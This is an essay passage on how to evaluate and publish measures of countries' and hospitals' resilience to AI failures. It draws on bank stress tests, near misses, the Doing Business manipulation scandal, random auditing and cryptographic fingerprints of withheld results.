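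Bank stress testing is probably the best precedent for a measure of AI resilience, because it tests whole institutions rather than individuals. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* finds that projected losses tracked real ones, but that the tests required banks to hold too little capital, especially during the European debt crisis. The error came from the regulatory formula that turned losses into a capital requirement. Evaluators of AI resilience could likewise predict correctly that a fault would close 40% of hospitals, but set the standard for "prepared" far too low.

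The other warning comes from European banks, which run their own stress-test models. *Modeling your stress away* presents evidence that they adjusted these models between tests to make projected losses smaller, whether or not the changes made the models more accurate. If AI developers or ministries estimate their own shutdown times, an evaluator should expect similar adjustments and keep the old estimates to see whether the new ones are shorter or longer.

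### Near misses, small incidents and comparisons within a country

Near misses are more common than disasters, and they show how real staff respond on a normal day. OpenAI had two alerts before the Hugging Face break-in, and scoring how the company handled them could have revealed its weakness before the attack, though this is a single case picked with hindsight.

The space shuttle program shows how near misses can mislead. Foam had come off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. An evaluator who counted safe landings would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Evaluators should instead score what an organisation changes after a near miss, since it may have escaped harm only by luck.

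Ordinary incidents, such as a failed update at one hospital, are more frequent still. Regulators could record how long each one takes to detect, stop and repair, and could have hundreds of results within a year. The postal experiment is a reason for some optimism, since how well countries returned undeliverable letters reflected their general state capacity, but it didn't test anyone in an emergency.

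Small incidents may also leave untested the resources that would be decisive in a large one. If each engineer can repair one hospital a day, a country with 10 engineers and a country with 40 would both repair 10 failed hospitals in a day. If 400 hospitals failed, the first country would need 40 days and the second 10. An evaluator can partly correct for this by recording how many staff were still free during each small incident.

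Comparing agencies or hospitals within one country solves part of the sample-size problem. Fifty hospitals in the same country have the same laws, ministry and roughly the same national wealth, so differences in their recovery are more likely to come from what they did themselves. A World Bank study of cyber incidents similarly compared industries within countries. If hospitals that had practised working on paper recovered faster from the next outage than similar hospitals that hadn't, that would be better evidence for the indicator than most comparisons between countries.

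It would not validate a ranking of countries. The bank stress tests appeared unbiased for the European Union as a whole, but *Back-testing European stress tests*, a version of the same study on the French banking supervisor's website, reports some evidence that the tests underestimated risks in certain countries. A study of only one country could not detect a bias that affects all its hospitals equally. Comparing hospitals within one country also cannot test national powers, such as the authority to order a model offline, because every hospital is under the same law.

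### How *Doing Business* lost its credibility

A measure that passes these tests can still fail once people have a reason to manipulate it. *Doing Business*, the clearest example, ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings, and the World Bank itself cited the index in projects worth $15.5 billion in lending.

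In 2017, a draft of the World Bank's next *Doing Business* report showed China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about the country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital. According to Machen and colleagues, lawyers the Bank later hired to investigate, aides to the Bank's president had staff calculate how China would rank with Hong Kong's data included. They found that when the Bank's leaders dropped that idea, a small group searched for figures it could plausibly change for China without affecting other countries. The published report ranked China 78th. The lawyers attributed the pressure on staff to the president's office, and to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers. They did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*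 reported that Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

Staff also altered data in the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the most improved country, and withheld credit for reforms in Azerbaijan. An internal audit found that nine of the 15 staff had felt pressure to manipulate data and that eight had complied. The Bank had a conflict of interest, because it sold advice to governments on how to raise their scores. An AI index would have the same conflict if its publisher sold consulting to the countries it ranked, or relied on a developer's goodwill for access to models.

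Apart from the misconduct, the index had a deeper weakness because it relied on lawyers and other experts to estimate how long a procedure would take for an imaginary company that followed every rule. The World Bank's separate surveys asked real companies how long they had waited. *Doing Business*, an outside review by Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), points out that the correlation across countries between the two measures of the time to start a business was nearly zero. An index that asked lawyers how fast a regulator could withdraw an AI model might be just as inaccurate. Hospitals that had received a test order would be a better source.

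Alfaro and colleagues recommended keeping the individual indicators but dropping the total and the ranking. They also wanted more respondents, chosen partly at random and always anonymous, and wanted the raw data and computer code opened to outside researchers. Machen and colleagues advised regular independent audits and keeping draft rankings within the team. The World Bank (2021) ended the publication.

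The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* stresses how powerfully rankings motivate governments to reform, and the Bank's managers had long argued that press coverage would fade without them. But the same motive drives the manipulation. In Devex's *After World Bank scandal, what's the future of Doing Business?*, former Bank official Paul Cadario says that without the ranking the index "would not have had the same gaming". For AI failures, the case for a ranking is even weaker because the scores would be too imprecise to support one. Publishing whether each country meets a fixed standard, such as reaching every hospital within a day, would keep some of the pressure to improve without making governments compete over differences that may not exist.

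Some self-reporting is unavoidable, because only governments and companies know certain facts. Random checks can keep it fairly honest. Suppose a government reports on 40 indicators and exaggerates five. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one false answer. If finding one leads the auditor to check all 40, the government is unlikely to gain from exaggerating.

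### Publishing scores without helping attackers

Openness would have made *Doing Business* harder to manipulate, but details about a country's defences can also help an attacker. Criminals who read that nobody at a regulator answers the telephone on Sunday nights would know when to strike. Publication doesn't carry this risk for accidental failures, such as a faulty update. But any weakness that slows the response to an accident would usually slow the response to an attack too, so an evaluator can't simply publish the scores for accidents and withhold those for attacks.

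Publishing a weakness reduces the danger as long as it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk of attack. Suppose a secret weakness carries a 1% chance of an attack each month and takes three years to fix, for a total of 0.36 expected attacks. If publication triples the monthly risk but embarrasses the government into fixing the problem in nine months, the total falls to 0.27. A missing law may take years to pass even after publication, but voters can't press for it unless they know it is missing. A ministry can arrange a missing night contact in a week, so the evaluator can report the gap privately first and publish once the ministry has had time to act, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

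Publishing national averages is also less dangerous than publishing results for named organisations. Publishing the share of German cloud users with a second provider, for example, would warn the public without showing attackers which companies to target. An evaluator could publish the method and national figures, and give named results only to the organisations concerned and to auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential.

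If the results are kept secret, outsiders still can't tell whether someone has altered the scores. To address this, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full results on the day they are completed. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if even one figure did. The evaluator should add some random text to the file first, or an attacker could work out the scores by trying likely combinations. When the results become safe to release, perhaps after a failure has tested them, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. The same method would prove that a forecast is as old as its author claims.
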